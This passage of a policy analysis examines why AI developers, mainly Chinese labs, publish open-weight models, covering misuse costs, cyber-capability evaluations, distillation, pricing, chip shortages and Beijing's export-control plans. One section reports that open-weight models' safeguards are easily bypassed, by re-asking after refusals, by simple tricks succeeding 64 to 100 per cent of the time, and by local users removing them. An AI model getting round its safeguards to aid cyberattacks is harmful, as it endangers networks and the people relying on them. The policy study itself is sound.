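A supplier can benefit from publishing its model without hurting anyone. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) analyzes this benefit, which belongs under G in the decision rule. In its setup, each of several teams chooses whether to open its AI model. A team that does so makes some progress because outsiders fix bugs and build extensions, and because a better reputation helps it recruit. Its competitors also make some progress by studying the model. Each team wants the largest possible lead over its best competitor, or the smallest possible gap if it is behind.

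If every other team keeps its model closed, a team gains by opening its own when

own gain from openness > increase in the best competitor's position

A team's place in the race affects whether opening its model helps it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is at 100 points, the second team at 90 and a trailing team at 70. If the trailing team opens its model, it gains 3 points, the second team gains 5 and the leader gains 1, so the trailing team's distance from the leader shrinks from 30 to 28. If the leader instead opens its own model, it gains 3 points and the second team gains 5, so its lead shrinks from 10 to 8. Mladenovic and colleagues therefore expect weaker teams to have more reason to publish their models, as long as the leaders learn little from them.

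The model contains no motive to arm a rival's rival, though its result looks like support for the idea. In the model, publication never slows the leader down, and helping the leader's closest competitor can backfire. If the second team started at 99 instead of 90, the trailing team's release would lift it to 104, leaving the trailing team 31 points behind the new leader instead of 30 behind the old one. A state that only cares about winning should dislike that outcome, but one that mainly fears being dominated might welcome it, because the two close competitors at the top would be occupied with competing against each other.

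Mladenovic and colleagues did not estimate these gains from data. They also assume that gains from different releases add up, though a tenth similar model probably teaches competitors less than the first did. They use their model to explain how a trailing developer could rationally publish, but they do not establish whether real developers gain enough from it.

### Harm that comes back to the supplier

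In Kroenig's theory, a weak state loses little by spreading nuclear weapons because it could never have invaded the recipient anyway. The harm from AI misuse doesn't depend on the power to invade, since a criminal with a downloaded model can attack a hospital in the supplier's capital as easily as one in Washington. A country's vulnerability depends instead on how much it relies on computer networks and how quickly it repairs them. The leading power may have more to lose, but it also has better models for defence.

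The size of this harm depends partly on how capable open-weight models are. AISI estimated the four-to-seven-month lag using 70 short cyber tasks and some longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

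These are AISI's newest measurements of the gap, from July 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the newer GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index and estimated that it was six to seven months behind. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew between July and October.

A lag of only months can still mean a large difference in capability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in a joint British and American test of the ability to build working attacks from software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Yet CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for such work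 a month earlier. For misuse, a model's absolute capability matters more than the gap, because a criminal attacking a small firm doesn't need the best model.

Safeguards on published models are fairly easy to get around. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got round this by asking again a few times. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Fasano and colleagues report that simple tricks defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that finding, but CAISI says more generally, in its assessment of GLM-5.2, that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards however strong they are.

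Some suppliers seem to take this harm seriously. Z.ai announced a two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro and removed cyber-related material from its training. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own cyber test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without these changes, but still did better than its predecessor. Removing knowledge is more promising than teaching a model to refuse because users can't restore the knowledge by deleting a safeguard, though a user with suitable data could train some of it back in.

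A company will usually count less of the harm than a state does. Commey describes a developer that weighs its profit against only the share of the damage it expects to bear itself. If that share is small, the developer may publish a model even though society would be better off if it didn't. It can also keep a model closed to protect its income when publication would have helped defenders. A government that leaves the decision to companies in effect lets them choose the value of H.

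### If a similar model is coming anyway

The chance that someone else will supply the recipient (q in the decision rule) was often low for nuclear plants. It is high for open-weight models, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all publish capable ones, sometimes within weeks of each other. A supplier that withholds its model may delay recipients only until another developer's next release.

Commey works out who gains from such a release. One developer has a model that is useful to both attackers and defenders. If it withholds the model, skilled attackers and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy or another company's model, and each group finds one at a constant average rate. The extra capability that immediate publication gives a group by time *t* is then

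u × e^(−λt)

Here u is how useful the model is to the group, and λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. In Commey's baseline, skilled attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders about 1.43 years. After one year, publication has added about 39 per cent of the model's usefulness for skilled attackers and 50 per cent for defenders, because more of the skilled attackers would have found a substitute by then anyway. Casual attackers gain almost the full amount, because they would hardly ever find a substitute.

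The same formula implies that published weights add almost nothing for the rival. As the leading power, it already has something better, so its λ is effectively infinite. A state with no model of its own and no access to American ones gains the most, so open release is selective in its effects even though anyone can download the weights. But as more developers publish, everyone can find substitutes more easily, and each release adds less.

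Commey also compared four policies for a planner who cares about society as a whole. Publication with safeguards came out best in about 44 per cent of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Giving selected defenders a head start before publication came out best in 31 per cent, allowing only API access in 18 per cent, and publication with almost no restrictions in 7 per cent.

Commey chose the ranges for illustration rather than estimating them, so these shares are not probabilities. With wider ranges, publication with safeguards and API access were almost level, at 33 and 32 per cent. The useful findings are that each policy is best under some assumptions, and that a head start helps only if defenders use it. If defenders take two years on average to install protection and attackers find a substitute in three months, even a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. The leading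 power faces the same problem when it relies on its lead over open-weight models to repair its networks.

### Wide supply as a check on concentrated power

People who favour open release often argue that the greater danger is one state or company having sole control of the best AI. Stafford and Trager think the winner of an AI race could dominate others more completely than the winners of past arms races did. If that is right, V becomes very large, and a supplier might accept a good deal of misuse to prevent such dominance.

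Commey's model includes a narrower version of this concern. If an AI model is kept behind an API, its provider might be hacked, fail, or fall under the control of a government that abuses it. In the main set of 2,048 combinations, API access was the best policy in about 26 per cent of cases where Commey set the harm from such failures low, and in about 13 per cent where he set it high. So a planner's view of concentrated power can matter as much as how quickly attackers find substitutes.

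Open release limits some kinds of dominance better than others. If a company raises its prices or cuts off a country, a free model from six months ago is a real alternative for most work, but it may not help at all against a military breakthrough that the leading power gets from its newest model. A six-month lag also becomes more dangerous if progress speeds up, as it would if the best models were doing much of the research on their successors. And a leader with far more chips can run many more copies of a model, even when its rivals have the same one.

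More evidence may not settle the conflict between the dangers of domination and misuse. Wider supply narrows the gap between the strongest actor and the rest, but it also adds to the total dangerous capability in the world. Misuse would probably cause many separate losses, some very large, while domination might never happen but could be impossible to undo. Even if they agree on all the facts, a small state with poor relations to the leading power may sensibly fear domination more, while a rich state with fragile networks may fear misuse more.

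### When open release beats selective transfer

Suppose a supplier can either secretly give its model to one hostile neighbour of the leading power or publish it. The secret transfer would constrain the leading power nearly as much as publication would, because the neighbour is well placed to use the model and the leading power is unprepared. Publication would bring the supplier more users and outside help, but it would also lead to much more misuse.

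| | Secret transfer to one state | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the rival's loss (V) | 8 | 9 |
| Payment, influence and outside help (G) | 1 | 3 |
| Harm to the supplier (H) | 2 | 8 |
| Expected punishment (p × C) | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Net gain if nobody else will publish a similar model | 4 | 3 |
| Net gain if somebody else will, with 80 per cent probability | −0.8 | 2.2 |

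If nobody else is likely to publish, the secret transfer is slightly better than publication, as a nuclear supplier would expect. Publication is better once the chance of a similar release by someone else passes 20 per cent. Above about 67 per cent, the secret transfer isn't worth making, because the supplier risks punishment for giving the recipient something it could soon have downloaded. The recipient would also have little reason to pay for it, which makes the transfer even less attractive than the table shows.

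Suppose misuse is more serious, so that open release harms the supplier by 12 instead of 8. If nobody else will publish, the supplier loses 1 by publishing and should hold back. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that someone else will publish, it can expect to gain 1.4 by doing so, because most of the harm would happen anyway and it would still get the benefits.

Several suppliers could reason like this at once. Each would publish because it expected the others to, and all would suffer harm they could have avoided if none had published. Nuclear suppliers had the same excuse before they agreed on common rules in the 1970s. An agreement among AI developers would be harder to keep, because a reactor seller that broke the rules could supply only a few customers, while a single developer that publishes its weights supplies everyone.

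## Why do AI developers behind the leaders give their models away?

Several Chinese companies that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic publish the weights of their main language models. The best known are DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; Alibaba, a retail and cloud-computing company that makes the Qwen models; and the start-ups Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Stanford HAI counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful models openly in December 2025. But ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max without publishing the weights, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

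A free model nearly as good as OpenAI's could take customers from OpenAI, so these releases look like a way to weaken the leading power's companies. They could also be advertising, or a way to sell something else.

### How far the models have spread

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese open models averaged 13 per cent of use over a year on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models. It measures use in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The often-repeated claim that these models' share rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent a year later compares the weakest week with the strongest ones.

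Chinese models now lead on OpenRouter by a wide margin. In the week ending 22 November 2026, the nine busiest models included six Chinese models, which processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens (53 per cent), and three American models, which processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). These totals apparently leave out every model below ninth place, so both countries' real shares are higher. The Chinese total counts models whether or not their weights are public, and a single DeepSeek model accounts for 31 per cent of all the platform's traffic.

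OpenRouter's figures leave out requests sent directly to a developer's own API and the use of consumer apps such as ChatGPT. They also leave out companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines, which would add to the Chinese total. Direct API and app use is probably much larger than use on companies' own machines, so the Chinese share of all AI use is likely to be well below 53 per cent.

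Most of this use isn't free, even when the weights are. In JDN's analysis of a year of OpenRouter data, *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, Chinese models offered at no charge made up only about 10 per cent of traffic. For the rest, customers pay somebody to run the model, though they pay little. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 per cent as Chinese models grew to more than half of its traffic.

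### Low cost and distillation

Developers can more easily give away a model that was cheap to make. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a survey written for the Indian research centre Takshashila, cites DeepSeek's statement that training its R1 model cost $294,000. That figure covers only the last stage of training, and the base model had already cost millions. The survey puts the cost of training a leading open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese developer 01.AI, says that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth of what the top American ones do, and they save some of the difference by building on each other's published models.

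Low costs make publication affordable, but they don't explain why a developer would let other firms run its model for free, since companies also sell things that are cheap to make.

Distillation may have lowered the costs further. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In July, days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make it. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*.

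Kratsios published no evidence with the accusation, but outsiders have found some signs of copying. Kotasthane and colleagues report that K3 sometimes calls itself Claude. They also cite a study which found that an earlier Kimi model was closer to one Claude model in how it used tools than Claude models were to each other. The name is weaker evidence than the tool use, because a model could pick it up from Claude's answers on the public internet. The timing may count against the accusation. A pseudonymous commentator quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* said that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally by April or May, before Fable had been available long enough to copy. Even if that is true, Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last weeks of training, or learned from older Claude models.

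Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, thinks distillation alone can't explain how close K3 is to the best American models. But if Moonshot did distil Fable, publishing K3 was also a form of retransfer, because it gave the world some of the ability that Moonshot had taken from Anthropic without consent.

### Fame and trust

Developers often say that openness makes them better known. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that open source was more cultural than commercial, and that contributing to it earned respect. Such respect also helps a company hire and raise money.

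Z.ai is the clearest case, because its director of product, Li Zixuan, has described how the company changed its mind. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li said the success of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 showed the company that it could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API. He also said that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API. They may accept the same model if they can run it themselves or rent it from an American host, so Chinese developers publish their models partly to get around this distrust.

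This was a public interview, where a company is unlikely to say that it wants to hurt American competitors. But Li's account fits the order of events, since Z.ai published its flagship after seeing another company gain from doing so.

### Making a rival's product cheap

To *commoditise* a product is to make it so easy to replace that nobody can charge much for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a customer can use either the best closed model or a free one, and pays $20 for computing either way.

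| | Routine job | Hard job |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the result with the closed model | $100 | $100 |
| Value of the result with the free model | $90 | $30 |
| Most the closed developer can charge if there is no free model | $80 | $80 |
| Most it can charge once there is one | $10 | $70 |

For the routine job, the free model leaves the customer $70 better off after paying for computing. The closed developer has to match that, so it can charge only the $10 by which its result is better. The free model, though not as good, has cut the closed developer's price by seven-eighths, from $80 to $10. It makes little difference to the price for the hard job.

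The company that published the free model earns money from its rival's loss only if it also sells something. A cloud company collects the $20 for computing and gains customers who would not have paid $80 for the model. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has given this as the company's reason for releasing open models. He expects them to increase demand for computing, and he has said that companies that only make models struggle to earn money from open ones. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, and Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of this growth to developers who build on Qwen. That is plausible, but demand for AI was also growing at other cloud companies, and customers can rent Qwen from Alibaba's competitors.

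DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot gain much less than Alibaba from cheaper models. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business. Stanford HAI says they work with customers who use other companies' computers, and cites a count of at least 72 Chinese local governments that had installed DeepSeek's models by March 2025. Moonshot sells subscriptions and API access.

Sales of Chinese hardware are a weaker motive. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights help Chinese chipmakers, who can tune their products to a published model. But Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and Chinese factories cannot make enough of them. For now, a foreign company that downloads a Chinese model is likely to run it on American-designed chips. Nvidia itself publishes its Nemotron models in the hope of selling more chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight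 insurgency*.

Free riding also makes it doubtful that Chinese companies publish their models mainly to hurt American competitors, since each would gain from lower American prices even if another company caused them. A government that wants the American leaders to earn less doesn't face this free-rider problem, because it benefits whichever Chinese company publishes.

### Subsidies and a crowded market

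By early 2026, Chinese regulators had registered 820 language models. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute this glut to cheap capital. State-controlled banks hold households' savings, local governments pay 20 to 50 per cent of the cost of computing for training, and too many companies enter the same market. They argue that the resulting price war pushes the price of a model to zero, much as overinvestment drove down the price of Chinese solar panels.

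In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, Luong (2026) adds that three provinces or regions have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half. She also notes that Chinese governments subsidise customers' use of models that are already cheap.

Subsidies can explain low prices and the number of competitors, but not why a company would publish its weights. Chinese manufacturers sold their surplus solar panels cheaply rather than giving them away. A subsidised AI developer could likewise offer a closed model at a very low price, and ByteDance, which operates in the same crowded market, has kept Doubao closed. A price war does make publishing easier to justify, because a company gives up little income if customers would have paid almost nothing.

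### Is it a shortage of chips?

A developer with too few chips to serve its model to customers can publish the model and let others run it. Even a company with enough chips to train a good model can run short, because training takes a fixed number of chips for weeks or months, while serving takes more chips as the number of customers grows.

Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, think China's shortage of chips is an important reason for its support of open models. They cite Liang, who told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. They also say that in 2025 the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. The Chinese figure is uncertain, since Luong mentions a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion, but American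 spending was several times higher by either estimate.

The best evidence for a shortage of computing capacity comes from Moonshot. It stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Chan told the magazine that publishing weights lets a developer use capacity that other companies have already paid for, but he did not think the shortage fully explained why developers publish them.

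Kotasthane and colleagues reject the chip shortage as an explanation for two reasons. First, Chinese cloud providers reportedly have more chips for running models than they need, and older chips are good enough for ordinary requests. Second, if a shortage were the cause, companies with few chips would open their models and those with many would keep them closed. Yet Alibaba, which has the most computing power in China, has published more than anyone, and Meta published Llama although no export control limited its supply of chips.

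Their evidence of spare capacity is out of date. The analysis they cite appeared in June 2025, and monthly traffic on OpenRouter grew about eighteenfold between September 2025 and August 2026. Luong cites a July 2025 report that data centres in the regions with cheap electricity were only 20 to 30 per cent full. But idle chips spread over distant provinces may be of little use to a start-up that must link dozens of good ones to run one copy of K3. According to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, DeepSeek raised its API prices significantly in mid-August 2026, which a company with many idle chips would have had less reason to do.

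Their argument about which companies publish their models is better, but it leaves out the closed models. ByteDance has a lot of computing power and keeps Doubao closed. Alibaba publishes most of its models but has held back Qwen 3 Max. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's managers cared more about API income, while its engineers wanted to publish everything. Companies that can serve many customers do seem to keep some of their most valuable models closed.

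The timing suggests that the chip shortage was not the main cause. The United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, and both Moonshot and Z.ai kept their main models closed for well over a year after that. They opened them in 2025, after DeepSeek's success. Moonshot also presented K3 as an open-weight model at its launch, before it stopped taking subscriptions, though it may have expected to run short of chips. A developer short of chips does lose less by publishing, since it gives up only customers it could not have served. The shortage also helps to explain why Beijing approves, which is most of what Cheung and Wang set out to show, but it explains less well why companies began publishing their models.

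### Do laggards open and leaders close?

In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that publishing a leading model would very likely be irrational. He thought laggards might publish theirs "to stir things up", since their models had no value if they stayed closed. Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025. The next month, an interviewer asked Yang whether the company had done so out of belief or as a market tactic, and he said both. He thought publication did not improve the base model but brought in customers, such as start-ups that could build a legal assistant on top of K2.

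The pattern he described in 2024 is the one that Mladenovic and colleagues' model predicts, and it fits most of the large developers.

| Company | Place in the race | Published | Kept closed | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Behind the American leaders | Kimi K2 and K3 | Its models before 2025 | Since 2025 |
| Alibaba | Behind | Most Qwen models | Qwen 3 Max | Partly |
| ByteDance | Behind | Some small models | Doubao | No |
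| Meta | Behind | Llama | Muse Spark | Until 2026 |
| OpenAI | Among the leaders | gpt-oss | Its flagship models | Yes |
| Nvidia | Behind in models, ahead in chips | Nemotron | | Yes |

Baidu, a Chinese search company, also fits this pattern. Its chief executive was one of the country's strongest advocates of closed models, but the company published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, after DeepSeek and Alibaba had won large followings with open ones.

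Meta is the hardest case for the rule that developers behind the leaders give their models away. It did more than any other company to popularise open weights when it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, and many Chinese developers built their first models on Meta's Llama. But in April 2026 it released Muse Spark through its own apps and an API, without downloadable weights, although it had not caught up. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis scored a later and stronger Meta model, Muse Wonder, at 44 on its index of general ability, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

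Being behind is therefore not enough to make a company publish its models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a developer might close its models while still behind. In the paper's theoretical model, a developer chooses a fee and a degree of openness, a customer builds an application on the developer's AI model, and a competitor later offers an alternative. Openness brings in business at once because it makes the developer's AI model easier to adapt, but some of what the developer discloses also makes it easier for the customer to switch. However, the customer also gets used to the developer's AI model, which gives it a reason to stay.

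If customers get little from that experience, the developer expects to lose them, so it discloses everything and charges a high fee for as long as they stay. If the experience is worth more to them, the developer can hope to keep them and becomes more secretive. If it is worth a great deal, the developer lowers its fee and can be more open again, though never completely. Its openness therefore depends on whether it thinks it can keep its customers, and a company can think so without leading the race. Meta, with billions of people already using its apps, has more reason to think so than a start-up in Beijing does, and ByteDance is in a similar position with its own apps.

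Xu and colleagues did not test this on data. Like Mladenovic and colleagues, they explain publication by ordinary self-interest. In their model, any help that publication gives a competitor only hurts whoever publishes.

The American releases show a similar calculation within individual companies. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025 but kept its flagship models closed, so it gave away only the models whose release would hurt its business least. Nvidia can publish everything it makes in this field because it earns its money from chips. Commercial interest is enough to explain both companies' choices, even without a foreign rival.

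### Have the releases weakened American developers?

Chinese models are much cheaper than American ones of similar ability. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on Artificial Analysis's index, but Luong gives the price of Kimi K2.5 as $1.20 per million tokens and that of GPT-5.2 as $4.81.

At first this caused American companies little trouble. The investor Tunguz (2025) observed in December that open models cost a tenth to a hundredth as much as closed ones, but their share of OpenRouter's traffic had stayed at 22 to 25 per cent for most of the year. He concluded that closed developers could still charge high prices for important work. Chinese models have since overtaken American ones on OpenRouter. Even so, Kotasthane and colleagues thought in August 2026 that American developers still had meaningful power over prices.

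The evidence since then is mixed. In Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026), the investor Cynthia Zhang says a leading American model is highly profitable for only about six months before its price starts to fall. Free Chinese models probably contribute to the decline, but American developers also undercut one another, and each new generation of models makes the last one worth less.

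OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion for two months, though the company says it is growing rapidly. Competition from Anthropic and Google could explain the two flat months as easily as competition from China. Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have grown without the Chinese releases, but they have plainly not stopped it from growing. Zhang expects Chinese developers to gain but doesn't think they will match the revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic soon.

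OpenAI spends more than it earns, so it depends on investors who believe in its future profits. Their confidence reacts more readily than its sales, and Kimi K3 tested that confidence in July 2026. Sycamore (2026), in *Kimi K3 shock*, calculated that the implied valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen by $392 billion within days. Neither company's shares traded on a stock exchange at the time, so the figure reflects guesses about their worth.

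Share prices suggest that Moonshot's launch did the most harm to another Chinese developer, Z.ai. On the Friday of the launch, Z.ai fell by almost 30 per cent in Hong Kong, while the Nasdaq 100 index was down by 1.0 per cent in the early afternoon and Nvidia by 1.2 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). The chip manufacturer TSMC lost 7 per cent and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 9 per cent, but investors had already been selling chip shares before the launch. Tolomia (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI launched its largest model ever*, also reported sharp falls among Moonshot's Chinese competitors. A customer who wants a cheap open model has to choose between Moonshot and Z.ai, so a better one from Moonshot hurts Z.ai directly.

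American developers may lose business without the United States losing much. Zhang says that Harvey, which makes legal software, is building its own models on Chinese open ones to depend less on closed developers. She also says that Fireworks AI, a California company that runs Chinese open models for large customers, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. So some of the money that customers stop paying OpenAI or Anthropic goes to other American companies, and customers keep some of it. The United States loses more if it needs the closed developers' profits to pay for its next generation of models.

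### Did the Chinese state start it?

The Chinese government supported open-source AI long before DeepSeek became famous. Its 2017 plan for AI promoted open platforms, and Luong finds the same aim in the 2021 five-year plan and a 2025 programme to spread AI through the economy. She also finds that state support coincided with rapid growth in open models. By Epoch AI's count, the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025.

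A general policy in favour of open source is weak evidence that the state caused these particular releases. Baidu, Moonshot and Z.ai all kept their main models closed for years under the same policy. American open models also nearly tripled in number between 2022 and 2025, from a much higher base. Luong herself leaves open whether the Chinese approach is a preferred strategy or an adaptation to the shortage of chips.

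The evidence suggests that the state was not behind DeepSeek, whose success persuaded others to publish their models. Stanford HAI finds that the company had little or no direct government support. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a high-level meeting only after DeepSeek's V3 model had attracted wide attention. Researchers cited by Stanford HAI say that the government has mostly created good conditions for open models and has seldom subsidised their developers directly, although some local governments now do more. Kotasthane and colleagues also found no sign of state involvement in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They suggest that Beijing saw a use for open models and amplified a practice that it hadn't started.

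Cheung and Wang call open weights part of a national strategy, and by 2026 that fairly describes what the government says. Xi Jinping praised open source at a conference in Shanghai that July. But nearly all the official statements and academic articles they cite date from 2025 or later, when the main companies were already publishing their weights, and Z.ai doesn't mention the government when it explains its own decision.

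The government could still have a written order to publish that no outsider has seen, as may be true of Pakistan's transfers. Anyone arguing that such an order exists would have to explain why ByteDance has been free to ignore it, and why officials were discussing limits on the release of the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026.

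## How do Washington and Beijing steer who gets capable AI?

By 2026 the Chinese government was promoting open-weight models abroad, though it did not start the practice of publishing model weights. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. He said China would also set up AI centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and let 30 countries use a Chinese system for predicting dangerous weather.

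The offer is modest. If 130 developing countries shared the training places equally, each would get about eight a year. Xi did not promise chips, or any model that Chinese companies had not already published.

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the development bank that China founded a decade earlier. Unlike the bank, which lent money, WAICO mainly offers access to models that anyone can already download without their country joining.

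In *Интеллектуальное большинство*, the Russian commentator Anna Sytnik writes that each member of WAICO will have one vote, and that its council will decide by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. The organisation may deal only with civilian uses of AI. China hosts the headquarters, and the agreement doesn't limit how much of the budget one donor may provide, so China could have far more influence than its single vote gives it. By 12 August, China's foreign minister counted 38 founding states, none of them from the G7 or the European Union.

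In September, at the New Delhi summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, Xi also proposed a China-led BRICS "community" for open-source AI, which would help members develop and use language models. The Business Times' *Xi pitches China-led open-source AI ecosystem at Brics summit amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the summit's joint declaration did not mention the idea. That is weak evidence that members were reluctant, because the group issued the declaration the day before Xi described the community.

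### What China expects in return

Chinese officials mostly talk about shared prosperity and giving countries a choice. Wang Jian, who designed Alibaba's cloud business and now runs a government-backed research institute, told Semafor that Chinese AI could be a resource for other countries, much like energy. Officials also criticise the United States, usually without naming it. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that certain countries were using closed systems and blacklists to break up the global AI industry.

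Chinese scholars are more open about what China gains. Zhang Huibin, a law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt Chinese open models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". He thinks this will work better than promoting the rules alone. There is some precedent. Semafor reports that Chinese companies helped shape United Nations standards on facial recognition, which many developing countries then adopted.

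Zhang and a co-author also point out that American law cannot easily stop published Chinese model weights from spreading worldwide. This comes closer to suggesting a wish to constrain the leading power, but they describe a gap in American law, not a government plan to exploit it.

Foreign observers disagree about how much China can gain. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees a rare chance for Beijing to make the world dependent on Chinese technology while the United States offers few cheap open models. Chan, whom Semafor also cites, thinks China's AI diplomacy lacks substance. Open weights alone are a poor way to create dependence because China cannot take them back. Dependence is more likely to come from what users need next, such as Chinese cloud services, chips and newer models.

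Before the November summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. China risked little by asking, since Washington was unlikely to accept. Still, a government building a coalition purely against the United States would hardly want it as a member.

### The limits Beijing has proposed

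China's support for openness does not cover everything its companies make. Cheung and Wang report that when the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on their most advanced models, officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

Chen Bing of Nankai University had already suggested a three-tier scheme at a meeting held by China's highest court in May 2026. Developers could publish basic, general-purpose technology after filing paperwork. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and come under export controls. Technology that bears on national security would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban publishing any weights that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. By late July, a commentary account run by state television was explaining the idea of tiers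 to the public.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. The draft would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The bans would cover programs that write and alter malicious code to attack sensitive systems, AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure, and models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data".

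The most important licence requirement concerns the weights, source code and design of large models. It would apply to a model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 calculations. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached this level, and the largest had used about a fifth as many, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).
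- It has at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Four Chinese models had passed this mark, among them Moonshot's Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or use. This could catch many smaller models too, because testing organisations rank models in different ways and the draft doesn't say which rankings count.

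The treatment of a model above these thresholds depends on how it leaves China. The table draws on *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, and *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), from The Straits Times.

| What the Chinese company does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Supplies a model whose weights are already public | No control |
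| Lets foreigners use the model through an API or app | No control |
| Publishes new weights | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Installs an unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

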